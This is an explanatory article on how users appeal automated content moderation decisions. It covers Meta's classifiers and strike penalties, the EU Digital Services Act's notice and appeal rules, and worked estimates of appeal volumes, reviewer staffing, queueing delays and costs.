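# Appealing automated platform decisions: tiered human review and independent ombuds bodies

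## What an appeal against an automated platform decision involves

An appeal against an automated platform decision is a request to review what an online platform's software did, or failed to do, about a post, an account, a seller or a worker. For example, a social network may delete a video, a marketplace may close a shop, or a delivery app may lock out a courier. The decision is automated if software makes it and no person decides the case. Machines now make most content moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) by the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. People appeal more decisions than any court system could handle. Users in the European Union appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms over about two years, and the platforms reversed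 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### From a score to a suspension

Meta is a convenient example because it publicly describes the steps of its system. The process begins with a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech or graphic violence, and a separate system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human review team. The Oversight Board explains that the severity of the suspected violation and how fast the post is spreading also count. Some removals need no new prediction, because Meta keeps banks of images and videos that its reviewers have already ruled on,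 and its software acts on any new upload that matches.

Platforms use thresholds to decide how to act on a prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform deletes every post scoring 0.95 or more and sends those scoring between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, about five of every hundred posts deleted at a score of 0.95 broke no rule, and the platform accepted those errors when it set the threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *a* be the harm of deleting a post that breaks no rule, *b* the harm of leaving up a post that does, and *p* the probability that the post breaks a rule. Deleting does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, or equivalently when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). A platform that deletes only at 0.95 or above is therefore acting as though a wrongful deletion were nineteen times as bad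 as leaving up a violation. If it considered the two equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5.

In 2023, after the Hamas attack of October 7 and the start of the war in Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. The change applied to all languages and to four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. Meta missed fewer violations but also removed a great deal of material that had broken no rule. The Oversight Board calls this effect drastic but gives no count. Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better model or a person with more context reduces both.

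A deletion can also add what Meta calls a strike to the user's account. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike on Facebook brings a warning, and from the second to the sixth, the user temporarily loses particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh brings a one-day ban on creating any content, the eighth three days, the ninth seven days, and the tenth and each later one thirty days. Meta disables the accounts of people who continue to break its rules after that. Strikes expire after one year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, and some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can end an account at the first occurrence. Instagram accounts can lose features such as live broadcasting, but Meta does not apply the timed suspensions there, and it disables an account that reaches a set number of strikes. In *Account Ban for Targeting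 Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board criticises Meta for not publishing the restrictions that Instagram users face before their accounts are disabled.

Strikes make a classifier's repeated errors more serious. If a classifier mistakes a clinic's medical photograph for pornography, it will probably do so again the next time the clinic posts one, and the clinic can face escalating penalties without ever breaking a rule. The Oversight Board warned that automation works so quickly that violations accumulate and disable accounts. Meta promises to cancel the strike and the restriction when an appeal succeeds. This corrects the record, but if Meta lifts a thirty-day ban on the twenty-ninth day, it is too late to prevent nearly all of the harm.

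### Two kinds of error

A wrongful action, or false positive, is a restriction that a platform imposes on someone who had not broken the rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is content or conduct that broke a rule but that the platform did not act on. Different people appeal these two kinds of error.

In one case, a classifier score led Meta's software to wrongly remove a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital during Israeli military operations in Gaza. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal based on a score as well. No one at Meta looked at the video at either stage. The Oversight Board took the case and overturned the removal.

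A Facebook post carried a video in which an AI-generated likeness of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário urged viewers to download an online game. People reported it as a scam more than 50 times, and it received more than 600,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake*. Meta left the post up on its first review, and a Facebook user then appealed to the Oversight Board, according to Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025). The Board reversed Meta's decision in June 2025 in a ruling also titled *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025).

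In the second case the appellant had lost nothing of their own and was complaining that Meta had failed to act. Rejecting a report can also be an automated decision, because Meta lets its technology decide whether to act on a reported post, without human review, when the technology can analyse the post. If only people whom the platform has restricted can appeal, their appeals will reveal wrongful restrictions but not wrongful failures to act. This will also push the platform towards leniency, since only its removals can be challenged.

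### The chain of remedies

Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, divides the procedure under the EU's Digital Services Act into four steps: the platform handles a report, states its reasons and hears an internal appeal, and then an external body hears a further appeal. For the person appealing, the process has five stages: notice of the decision, two internal reviews, an outside body and a court. Splitting the internal appeal in two creates tiered review, in which every appeal gets a quick first review and a smaller number go on to slower, more expert review.

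At the *notice* stage, the platform tells the person what it did and why. Software can send this message within seconds and at almost no cost, but it adds no independence to the process. The later stages all depend on notice, because people cannot contest a charge they have not seen. When the Oversight Board invited comments on account bans for its 2026 case, it received more than 750 valid submissions. Many came from users who had received no explanation or could find no way to appeal, and many others denied posting anything like the child exploitation material Meta accused them of posting. The Board did not verify each claim, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the submissions cannot establish an error rate, but they do show how users experience a ban without usable notice.

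In the first internal review, the platform checks its own decision, free of charge to the user and often within hours or days. This catches obvious mistakes with little effort, but it is the least independent stage of review. The Al-Shifa case shows how little it can achieve, since a second score from a similar model mostly repeats the first. The review has a real chance of changing the result only if it includes something new, such as the user's explanation, a different model or a human reader.

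*Second internal review.* A specialist spends more time on the case and sees more of the context. The wait grows to days or weeks, the platform's costs rise, and the reviewer still works for the platform. A second review can still lead to a very different outcome. In the account-ban case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. After the journalist's first complaint, Meta's internal team removed a different post, which abused her in sexual terms. Meta identified the two threats and disabled the account only after her second complaint. The journalist got both reviews by complaining to Meta employees she knew, and the Oversight Board objected that Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly when it appeared.

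A second reviewer also needs powers that the first one lacked. Engadget reported that in the Ronaldo case, the Board found that Meta's ordinary reviewers had no authority to enforce the rule against impersonating a famous person to defraud people. Another reviewer under the same instructions would have reached the same answer. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, the gravest penalty, although the company began moving towards AI-first enforcement in March 2026.

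*Outside body.* Here, for the first time, somebody who does not work for the platform looks at the case. The price is delay, usually of weeks or months, and the need for the platform to hand over the content and its reasons. Someone must also pay for the reviewers. Outside bodies come in several forms:

- An ombuds body is an independent office that investigates individual complaints, usually free to the complainant. It can also report on faults that keep recurring, and in most cases it recommends a remedy and cannot order one.
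- A dispute settlement body is an organisation that a national authority has certified, under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, to review platform decisions. The user chooses the body and pays little or nothing, and neither side has to accept the result, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out.
- A court-like board selects a small number of cases and publishes reasoned rulings that it expects the platform to apply to many others. The Oversight Board is the best-known example.
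- An arbitrator is a private judge whose authority comes from a contract between the parties, sometimes a clause in the platform's own terms of service. The award binds both sides and leaves little room to go to court afterwards.

*Court.* For an ordinary user who has signed no arbitration agreement, only a judge is both independent of the parties and able to order the platform to comply. But litigation is slow and expensive, and few people will sue over one deleted post. In the EU, Article 21 lets a user go to court at any stage without trying the other remedies first.

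### The minimum in European law

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, sets minimum requirements for the internal part of this chain, mostly in two articles. The wording below comes from the final text published by the Council of the European Union.

Article 17 concerns notice. It binds every hosting service, meaning any service that stores material for its users, and small companies are not exempt. When such a service restricts someone on the ground that their material is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty covers removals and demotions, stopped payments, the suspension of a service and the closure of an account. The statement must contain at least:

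- what the restriction is, how long it lasts and, where relevant, in which territory it applies;
- the facts behind it, including whether somebody's report prompted it;
- whether the provider used automated means to find the material or to decide;
- the law or the contract term on which the provider relies, and why the material falls under it;
- how the person can contest the decision.

The duty takes effect no later than the day the restriction begins. It does not apply if the provider has no contact details for the user, if the material is deceptive high-volume commercial content (spam), or if the provider is carrying out an official order against illegal content. Under Article 16, a person whose report the platform has rejected gets a less detailed notice that gives the decision, the routes for contesting it, and whether software processed the report.

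Article 20 governs the internal appeal. It applies to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread material to the public, but exempts micro and small enterprises unless the EU has designated them as very large platforms. Users must have at least six months to complain from the day the platform informs them of its decision, and the process must be free, electronic and easy to use. People who submitted a report and disagree with the outcome have the same right to complain. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". In every case, it must give the complainant a reasoned answer and tell them about the dispute settlement bodies.

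Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving those decisions to software alone. This applies only to appeals, so a platform may still make the original decision entirely by software, though EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. How much human work Article 20(6) requires is debatable. On a strict reading, a person must take part in deciding each complaint, since the rule refers to "the decisions" and not to the system as a whole. The word "supervision" supports a looser reading, on which qualified staff oversee a process that software mostly carries out. Rejecting an appeal on a classifier score alone, as in the Al-Shifa case, would plainly breach the rule on the strict reading. On the looser reading, a platform could at least try to defend the rejection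 by pointing to the people who monitor the system.

The text also sets no deadline for platforms, which must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, whereas an outside body normally has 90 days. It does not require a second internal review. It also does not adjust the procedure to the penalty, so users have the same rights whether a post is demoted or an account is closed. Husovec agrees, "to a limited extent", with those who would reserve a highly structured process for terminated accounts and lost income and offer less for a label on a sensitive post. The case for grading procedures by severity is strong at high volume, because reviewers' time is scarce and users' losses are so unequal. But a platform that may sort cases by severity can also understate the severity of its own mistakes.

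There is also a gap when platforms miss violations, because the reports that Article 16 describes concern illegal content. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms and conditions. Someone who reports a lawful post for breaking a platform's rules therefore has a less certain right to appeal than someone whose post the platform removes under those rules.

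### Four goals that can conflict

People build appeal systems to correct individual errors, give those affected a hearing, restrain the platform's power, and improve the software. A design that does well at one of these can still do badly at the rest.

In the clearest example, a Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and the software then removed copies of it across the platform. 215 users appealed, and 98% of them won. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, so the software kept removing it from the posts of people who had done nothing wrong. Judged by its overturn rate, the share of decided appeals that end in reversal, the system was correcting errors almost perfectly, but the successful appeals did nothing for users who hadn't appealed. Correcting the software would have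 required one more step, in which a run of successful appeals against the same entry triggers a check of that entry.

A ruling on one appeal can lead to human review for many people who never filed one. Meta's nudity classifier once removed an Instagram post on the symptoms of breast cancer, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The Oversight Board advised Meta to improve how its software handles text on images, and Meta did so in 2021. According to the Board, over 30 days in early 2023 the change meant that 2,500 additional posts went to human reviewers instead of being deleted by the software. Some of those posts may still have broken the rules.

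An appeal can also give users a hearing. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta began letting people who appeal a hate speech removal indicate what they had meant. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten of those appealing used the option, suggesting that people want to explain themselves. Of those who used it, one in three chose "it was a joke" and one in five said they had wanted to raise awareness. The Board gives no overturn rate for these appeals, so it is unknown whether the explanations changed many outcomes. Software may come to correct more errors than a hurried reviewer does. Meta reports that in early tests its newer AI systems caught more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These are the company's own results from one policy area, but if they held up for appeals, an automatic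 first review could be more accurate than a human one and still leave the user feeling, with some reason, that nobody had listened.

In an ordinary appeal, the rule and the system's settings are taken as given, so restraining a platform requires someone who can question both. In 2023, a user in Gaza might have won back a video without being able to contest Meta's choice to lower its thresholds. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, argue that independent oversight is necessary whether people or AI systems moderate content. They have an institutional interest in that conclusion, but their point does not depend on it, because greater accuracy only makes a system enforce a bad rule more thoroughly.

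The account-ban case of 2026 shows the use and limits of a body that restrains a platform. The Oversight Board held that Meta had been right to disable the account, but criticised the policy behind the ban because it left no option for grave violations between permanent removal and letting strikes accumulate. It also called for appeals in which users can give their reasons in writing. The Board heard the case only because Meta referred it. Its present charter does not let it hear users' own appeals over lost accounts, so it could use the hundreds of public comments as evidence about Meta's system but could not restore the commenters' accounts.

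## Estimating the caseload and the staff it needs

A platform can give complaints the review that Article 20 requires only if it has enough people to read them. How many it needs depends first on how many appeals arrive. People who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people who broke the rule, so the two groups need separate appeal rates. Let *N* be the number of automated actions in a month, *e* the share that are wrongful, *w* the appeal rate among people the platform wrongly restricted, and *r* the appeal rate among those it rightly restricted. The number of appeals is then

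*A* = *N* × [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*]

Suppose a platform takes 10 million automated actions a month, each against a different person, and 4% of them are wrongful. It wrongs 400,000 people, and if 15% of them appeal, they file 60,000 appeals. If 2% of the other 9.6 million people appeal, they file 192,000. The platform receives 252,000 appeals, 24% of which have merit. The remaining 340,000 wronged people never appeal, so even a flawless review would correct only 15% of the platform's errors. The 24% is a little below the 30% of appeals that ended in reversal in the European Commission's two-year count. Reviewers also make mistakes, however, so a reversal does not always mean the appeal had merit.

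Ten million is a plausible volume. Facebook's software removed 19.3 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements, Marketplace listings and demotions, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). That is about 3.2 million a month. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). That is about 16 million automated removals a month.

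### Finding the error rate and the appeal rates

The error rate is hard to measure because nobody has checked most of the decisions that went unappealed. The number of successful appeals gives only a minimum. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proves that a platform has made at least as many wrongful removals as it reverses on appeal, provided that the reviewers saw the same evidence and applied the same standard. In the invented example, the true error rate is 4%, but if reviewers made no mistakes, the minimum would be 60,000 errors, or 0.6% of all actions.

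To estimate its error rate, the platform must have experts recheck a random sample of its actions. Global Dating Insights reports that, according to TikTok, later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025. An error rate of 2.4% would reduce the wrongful actions in the example from 400,000 to 240,000, but appeals would fall by only 8%, to 231,200. Accuracy affects the number of people wronged far more than the caseload. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a fall in precision from 99% to 98% doubles the wrongful removals per million removals, from 10,000 to 20,000. At the example's appeal rates, those 10,000 extra errors would add 1,300 appeals.

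The same sample gives the two appeal rates. If experts recheck 10,000 of the invented platform's actions, they will find about 400 wrongful ones, and the platform's records will show that about 60 of those 400 people appealed. That puts *w* at 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. But a single sample can mislead if it mixes very different kinds of decision. Spam accounted for 56% of Facebook's automated removals in the EU. Software made more than 99% of the spam removals but only 11% of those for violence and incitement. Running the calculation separately for each policy, language and penalty and then adding up the results reduces this risk.

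The formula also omits people who complain that the platform left something up. Facebook users in the EU sent about 654,000 notices of illegal content in the first half of 2025, and about 527,000 of these led to no removal or restriction. The people who sent those notices can also appeal, and a platform can estimate how many will in the same way, starting from the number of reports it rejects.

### From appeals to reviewers

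At three minutes each, the example's 252,000 appeals take 12,600 hours. A full-time employee is paid for about 173 hours a month but spends some of them on leave, training, breaks and meetings. If 120 hours remain for reviewing, the appeals would take up all the reviewing time of 105 people. A team with no spare time cannot catch up after a bad week, so the platform plans for reviewers to be busy for 85% of their reviewing time, a share known as utilisation. Dividing 105 by 0.85 gives 124 reviewers.

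The 120-hour figure may be too high. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, surveyed 19 moderators in the United States who worked 37.7 hours a week on average and spent 4.68 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Over a five-day week, that is about 100 hours a month, and at 100 productive hours the platform would need 148 reviewers. The sample is small, though, and the moderators may also have spent time on milder material, which would raise their productive hours.

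Published figures for time per case mostly describe first decisions. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds. Slashdot's *Behind TikTok's Boom*, summarising a 2022 investigation by Time, describes a TikTok moderator with a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each one. An appeal should take longer, since the reviewer must also read the user's explanation and reconsider the earlier decision. Three minutes is a guess at how much longer, so a platform should time its own reviewers.

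Appeals with merit probably take the most time. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a paper on e-commerce appeals, examined 27 cases and found that reviewers took an average of 4.89 investigative steps in cases they overturned and 2.00 in the rest. The sample is tiny, and the number of steps is only a rough guide to time. But if time rose in proportion to steps, and an appeal without merit took three minutes, one with merit would take more than seven, and the platform would need 166 reviewers.

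The table shows how the staff requirement changes when one assumption in the invented example doubles.

| Change | Appeals a month | Share with merit | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252,000 | 24% | 124 |
| Error rate from 4% to 8% | 304,000 | 39% | 149 |
| Appeal rate of the wrongly restricted from 15% to 30% | 312,000 | 38% | 153 |
| Appeal rate of the rightly restricted from 2% to 4% | 444,000 | 14% | 218 |
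| Minutes per appeal from 3 to 6 | 252,000 | 24% | 247 |

The time spent on each appeal has the largest effect on staffing. At 36 seconds per appeal, the pace of a fast first decision, the platform would need 25 people, and at ten minutes it would need 412. The appeal rate among people who did break the rule has the next largest effect, because there are 24 of them for every person wronged. Raising their appeal rate by one percentage point adds 96,000 appeals, while the same increase among the wronged adds only 4,000. A platform that makes appealing easier for everyone can therefore expect most of the additional work to come from appeals that fail. The error rate has the smallest effect of the four. Wrongful actions could double while the appeal workload rose by only a fifth, so a platform that watched only its workload could miss the increase.

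### Queues and waiting times

Under Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the average number of open appeals in a system that is keeping up with new appeals equals the average number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays open. The hypothetical platform receives 8,400 appeals a day, so if it takes two days on average to decide one, about 16,800 are open at any time. If its records show 42,000 open appeals, the average time to decide one is five days.

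Little's law requires the mean handling time, but platforms often publish only the median. Meta reports a median of 9.2 hours to act on a notice of illegal content on Facebook. If the mean were also 9.2 hours, and about 3,600 notices arrived a day, some 1,400 would be open at any given time. The true number is probably higher, because a few very slow cases would raise the mean without changing the median.

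Waiting times also depend on utilisation, rising steeply as it approaches 100%. For one reviewer with randomly arriving cases and variable handling times, the standard formula for the average wait is *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *s* is the average handling time and *ρ* is utilisation. At three minutes a case, the average wait is 17 minutes at 85% utilisation, 57 minutes at 95% and almost five hours at 99%. At 100% or more, the queue grows indefinitely.

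A large team keeps waits much shorter, because a new case can go to whoever is free. If the 124 reviewers cover the whole day and night, about 21 are on duty at once, and at 85% utilisation an appeal waits about 20 seconds on average. Some platforms lose this advantage. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), they commonly assign jobs to reviewers at random to even out their mental workload, which in effect gives each reviewer a separate queue. Even then, the average wait at 85% utilisation is 17 minutes, so ordinary random variation cannot explain why people wait weeks for an answer.

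### Why surges matter more than averages

Appeals come in waves, because one faulty entry in an image bank or one lowered threshold can affect hundreds of thousands of people in the same week. If people appealed independently of each other, the invented platform's monthly total of 252,000 would typically vary by about 500 (its square root), or 0.2%, and the team could absorb that because it has about 15% of its time to spare.

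If appeals triple for one month, to 756,000, 124 reviewers working without pause can decide 297,600 of them, leaving a backlog of about 458,000. When volume returns to normal, the reviewers can decide only 45,600 more appeals a month than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes ten months. If they answer appeals in order of arrival, someone who appeals on the last day of the surge waits about 46 days. The average wait over the eleven months is 23 days.

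Recovery time depends heavily on how much spare time the team had before the surge. When the caseload triples for one month, recovery takes (3*ρ* − 1)/(1 − *ρ*) months. With 111 reviewers, normally busy 95% of the time, the platform would have saved 13 salaries but needed 34 months to recover. With 140 reviewers, normally busy 75% of the time, it would have needed five months. Getting through the surge with no backlog would take 315 reviewers, who would be idle for two thirds of their productive time in a normal month. Few platforms would pay for that, so most need a plan for surges as well as a staffing level.

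### Research on review capacity

In *QUEST*, an early account of planning for such problems, Facebook researchers Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a program that simulates the company's human review system. It replays past review tasks through queues of similar work, using reviewers' real schedules and skills, and records how long each task takes from arrival to decision. Managers can test a change, such as hiring people or moving a queue to another office, before making it.

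In one small example, reviewers in Texas had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Moving another queue to them raised the work by about 3%, to 1,653 hours, and their utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The numbers in the paper's graphs are disguised, and all its results are presented as indications of direction, but queueing theory predicts the same steep rise.

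Makhijani and colleagues built a simulation because standard formulas assume steady arrivals and enough reviewers, and Facebook had neither. The harm from delay also depended on how many people would see a post while it waited, which nobody knew when the post entered the queue. The simulation can add 200 hours of artificial work to a queue to show how a surge would affect it. They also found that reviewers' productive hours often differed from their working hours, and estimated the gap partly from periods without mouse or keyboard activity. An appeals staffing plan based on paid hours would therefore overstate capacity.

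In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied which posts should go to human reviewers when there are too few of them. They write that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, and that existing systems typically keep their thresholds for human review fixed, however long the queue is. Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the harm expected from letting software decide alone is greater than the loss from delaying other cases. It estimates that loss from the number of similar cases already waiting. They prove that, as posts stay in circulation longer, losses under this rule grow more slowly than if software or people decided everything. But they assume that human reviewers are always right, which is generous. If the rule were applied to appeals, two people with identical cases could also be treated differently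 because one of them appealed in a busy week.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) addresses unpredictable view counts by proposing a way to order cases when the harm from leaving them in the queue changes over time. Appeals have the same difficulty, since a news video loses most of its audience within days, while a closed shop keeps losing income until it reopens.

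Tonneau and colleagues estimated the capacity needed to moderate hate speech on Twitter. They calculated how many tweets could be reviewed in a day by multiplying the number of moderators by tweets per hour and hours worked, then dividing by the number of people who review each tweet. They assumed 100 tweets an hour. They also assumed three reviewers per tweet, because trained annotators had agreed only moderately on what was hateful. The moderators Twitter reported would have prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% across eight languages would have taken 21,665 moderators, or 7,222 with one reviewer per tweet. Appeals staffing also rises in proportion to the number of people who read each case, so the invented platform needs 247 reviewers if two people must read each appeal.

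### What an appeal costs

Moderator pay varies too much for a single figure for the cost of an appeal to be useful. Payscale's *Average Content Moderator Hourly Pay* (2026) and ZipRecruiter's *Online Content Moderator Jobs* (2026) give US averages based on each site's own data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports the base wage of outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana. longform.social relays what TikTok moderators in several countries say they earn, which is weaker evidence. Tonneau and colleagues calculated wages by language from a US rate of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, rather than observing them.

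The table applies these wages to the invented platform. It counts all 173 paid hours a month for each of 124 reviewers and divides the total by 252,000 appeals.

| Pay | Source | Wage cost per appeal |
|---|---|---|
| £65 a month, Ghana, base wage | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | £0.03 |
| $4.53 an hour, Arabic, based on prices in Egypt | Tonneau and colleagues | $0.39 |
| £24,000 a year, London | longform.social | £0.98 |
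| $20.44 an hour, US average | Payscale | $1.74 |
| $27.45 an hour, US average | ZipRecruiter | $2.34 |

Some moderators earn far more. In *I've Seen Enough*, 58% of the moderators surveyed earned at least $90,000 a year. At those salaries, the cost would be $3.69 or more.

At Payscale's average, the platform pays about $439,000 a month in wages, or 4 cents for each automated action it takes. It pays $7.32 in wages for every appeal with merit, since its staff must also read the appeals that fail. Managers, training, software, offices and psychological support can add a great deal to the cost, as can any fees the platform owes to outside bodies. If these doubled the cost, each appeal would cost about $3.50.

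The usual shortcut for estimating the cost of a review is to multiply review time by the hourly rate. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) uses it to compare people with AI models that check videos for advertisers, and finds every model much cheaper than human review. In the invented example, the shortcut would give $1.02 for three minutes at Payscale's wage, but this leaves out over 40% of the wage bill because it ignores breaks, training and idle time. Counting those hours makes the models look even cheaper relative to people, but does not show whether they decide appeals as well.

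Appeals in less common languages cost more to review. Suppose 1% of the invented platform's appeals, or 2,520 a month, are in one such language. Reviewing them takes 126 hours a month, slightly more than one person can do. Two people would be busy only about half the time, so at the same wage each appeal would cost $2.81 instead of $1.74, and when one of them was on leave, the other would fall behind.

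Platforms have often had few or no moderators for such languages. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or 41% fewer, as Social Media Today reports. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six companies and found that the smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. It also found far fewer moderators per unit of content for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than for English. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, also noted that reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube show limited capacity for smaller languages. These figures cover all moderators, and presumably fewer handle appeals, so an appeal in Maltese may go to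 someone reading a machine translation.

### When appeals exceed capacity

To clear the example's backlog in three months instead of ten, the platform would need to hire 45 more reviewers, at a wage cost of about $480,000 at Payscale's average. They would have to be trained and available when the surge ends, which is difficult if nobody predicted the surge. The platform can also shift part of the burden to reviewers by raising their performance targets during a surge. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that nearly all moderators' pay depends on such targets, with bonuses of up to a quarter of their total salary. Higher targets make each reviewer faster at no extra cost to the company, but the reviewers suffer stress or lose income.

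A deadline for answering appeals does not add review capacity. If the invented platform had to answer all 756,000 appeals within the surge month using its 124 reviewers, they would have 71 seconds for each one instead of three minutes. Everyone would get an answer on time, but reviewers would miss more errors, and the people harmed would not be able to tell. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, instead caps the total time reviewers spend in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, and lets cases wait so that reviewers do not have to rush. This keeps each review thorough, but appellants wait longer, and the queue grows without limit if more work keeps arriving than the cap allows. A platform could also give people less time to file, but this would hurt those who learn late that they have been restricted. The EU rules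 this out by requiring a filing period of at least six months.

Temporary restoration lifts the restriction on everyone who appeals until a reviewer has decided, which spares wrongly restricted users the harm of waiting. In a normal month, the invented platform would restore 60,000 people who had done nothing wrong and 192,000 who had broken a rule. This reduces harm overall only if a day of wrongful restriction is more than 3.2 times as bad as a day on which a real violation stays up. That may be true when the restriction stops a seller's income and the violation would be a mislabelled listing, but it will not be true for threats or scams, which harm other users. Rule-breakers would also learn that appealing delays enforcement. If their appeal rate rose from 2% to 4%, the platform would need 218 reviewers, and the queue would get longer.

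Taking fewer automated actions reduces the number of appeals. If the invented platform stopped taking the million actions a month in which its software is least confident, and a fifth of these had been wrongful, it would halve its wrongful actions to 200,000 and receive 46,000 fewer appeals. It would also leave 800,000 violations in place, which would harm the people who come across them. This is the only one of the five measures that helps wronged people who never appeal, because it prevents the mistake. It works too slowly to clear an existing backlog, but if a faulty classifier caused the surge, the platform should switch it off before hiring anyone.

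The cheapest option for the platform is to narrow the grounds of appeal, for example by accepting only appeals that offer new information or identify a specific mistake. If this halved appeals from both rule-breakers and wronged people, 62 reviewers would be enough, but the number of wronged people who never get a review would rise from 340,000 to 370,000. The rule would have to discourage rule-breakers much more than wronged people. A demanding form may do the reverse, because a professional spammer can learn what to write, while a first-time user with poor English may give up.

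## Telling people what was decided and taking in their appeal

A demanding form can stop wrongly restricted people from appealing. Some also never see the notice, cannot tell from it why they were restricted, or find that the appeal button is inside an account they can no longer open. Hiring more reviewers does not fix these problems, because they occur before any reviewer sees the case. On the invented platform from the last section, 340,000 wrongly restricted people a month never appeal, and the main ways to reach them are a better notice and a better form.

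### What belongs in the notice

A notice can cover every point that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires, from the penalty to the routes of appeal, without making clear what the recipient did wrong. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, alleges in a complaint about Instagram that the platform typically refers to the law or its own terms without addressing the circumstances of the case. One user writes on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta links to a section of its rules but does not identify the post or chat message that broke them. These are allegations by a campaigning organisation and an unverified commenter, but recipients can check whether they are true of their own notices.

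Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a clinic's photograph of a surgical scar as pornography. If the notice mentions only "our rules on nudity", the clinic can't tell which of its hundreds of photographs was removed, and can only reply that it never posts anything indecent. A better notice would include the photograph and its date, the rule and its exception for medical images, and the fact that software removed the photograph without human review. The clinic could then address the point in dispute in one sentence, which would also save the reviewer time.

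Knowing that software made the decision helps people choose their argument, since software often misses context that a person would notice. The Oversight Board also wants platforms to disclose any government request behind a ban, because the user may then have a complaint against the government as well as the platform. It asks for notices in a language the user understands, and for a page where users can see and download their past violations, current penalties and the progress of any appeal. Another commenter suggested to the Board that every ban and appeal outcome should carry a reference number. This would take little effort and would let an outside body and the platform confirm they were discussing the same decision.

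The rules that a notice links to must also be consistent. The Oversight Board found that one Meta page lists a 30-day restriction after five strikes, while another lists it only after ten. A user who reads both cannot tell whether the penalty is correct.

Platforms can object that detailed notices teach rule-breakers how to avoid detection. This is a good reason to withhold the classifier's score or the feature that triggered it, which a spammer could use to adjust the next message. It is a much weaker reason to withhold which item was removed and which rule was applied, because spammers can already see which of their posts have disappeared. The platform cannot send child exploitation images back to the user, but it can still give the time of the upload and the device used, which would help someone whose account a stranger had taken over. Some of the commenters in the Board's account-ban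 case said their accounts had been taken over in this way.

### How long the window stays open

The six-month minimum for appeals in EU law is generous for one deleted post but can be too short for strikes, which Meta counts for a year. A first strike usually brings only a warning, so the user has little reason to contest it. If later strikes lead to a ban eight months after the first, the first still counts, but the law lets the platform refuse to reconsider it. A platform could avoid this by letting people contest a strike for as long as it counts against them. It would also have to keep the removed item for that long so that a reviewer could see it.

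New evidence can also appear after an appeal has failed. One user told the Oversight Board that they had lost their accounts over a rights holder's complaints, which the rights holder later withdrew, but that Meta appeared to allow only one appeal. A platform can allow another appeal when the user submits material that was not available the first time. If users have to state on the form what is new, staff can quickly reject appeals that only repeat earlier ones.

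### The Commission's case against Meta

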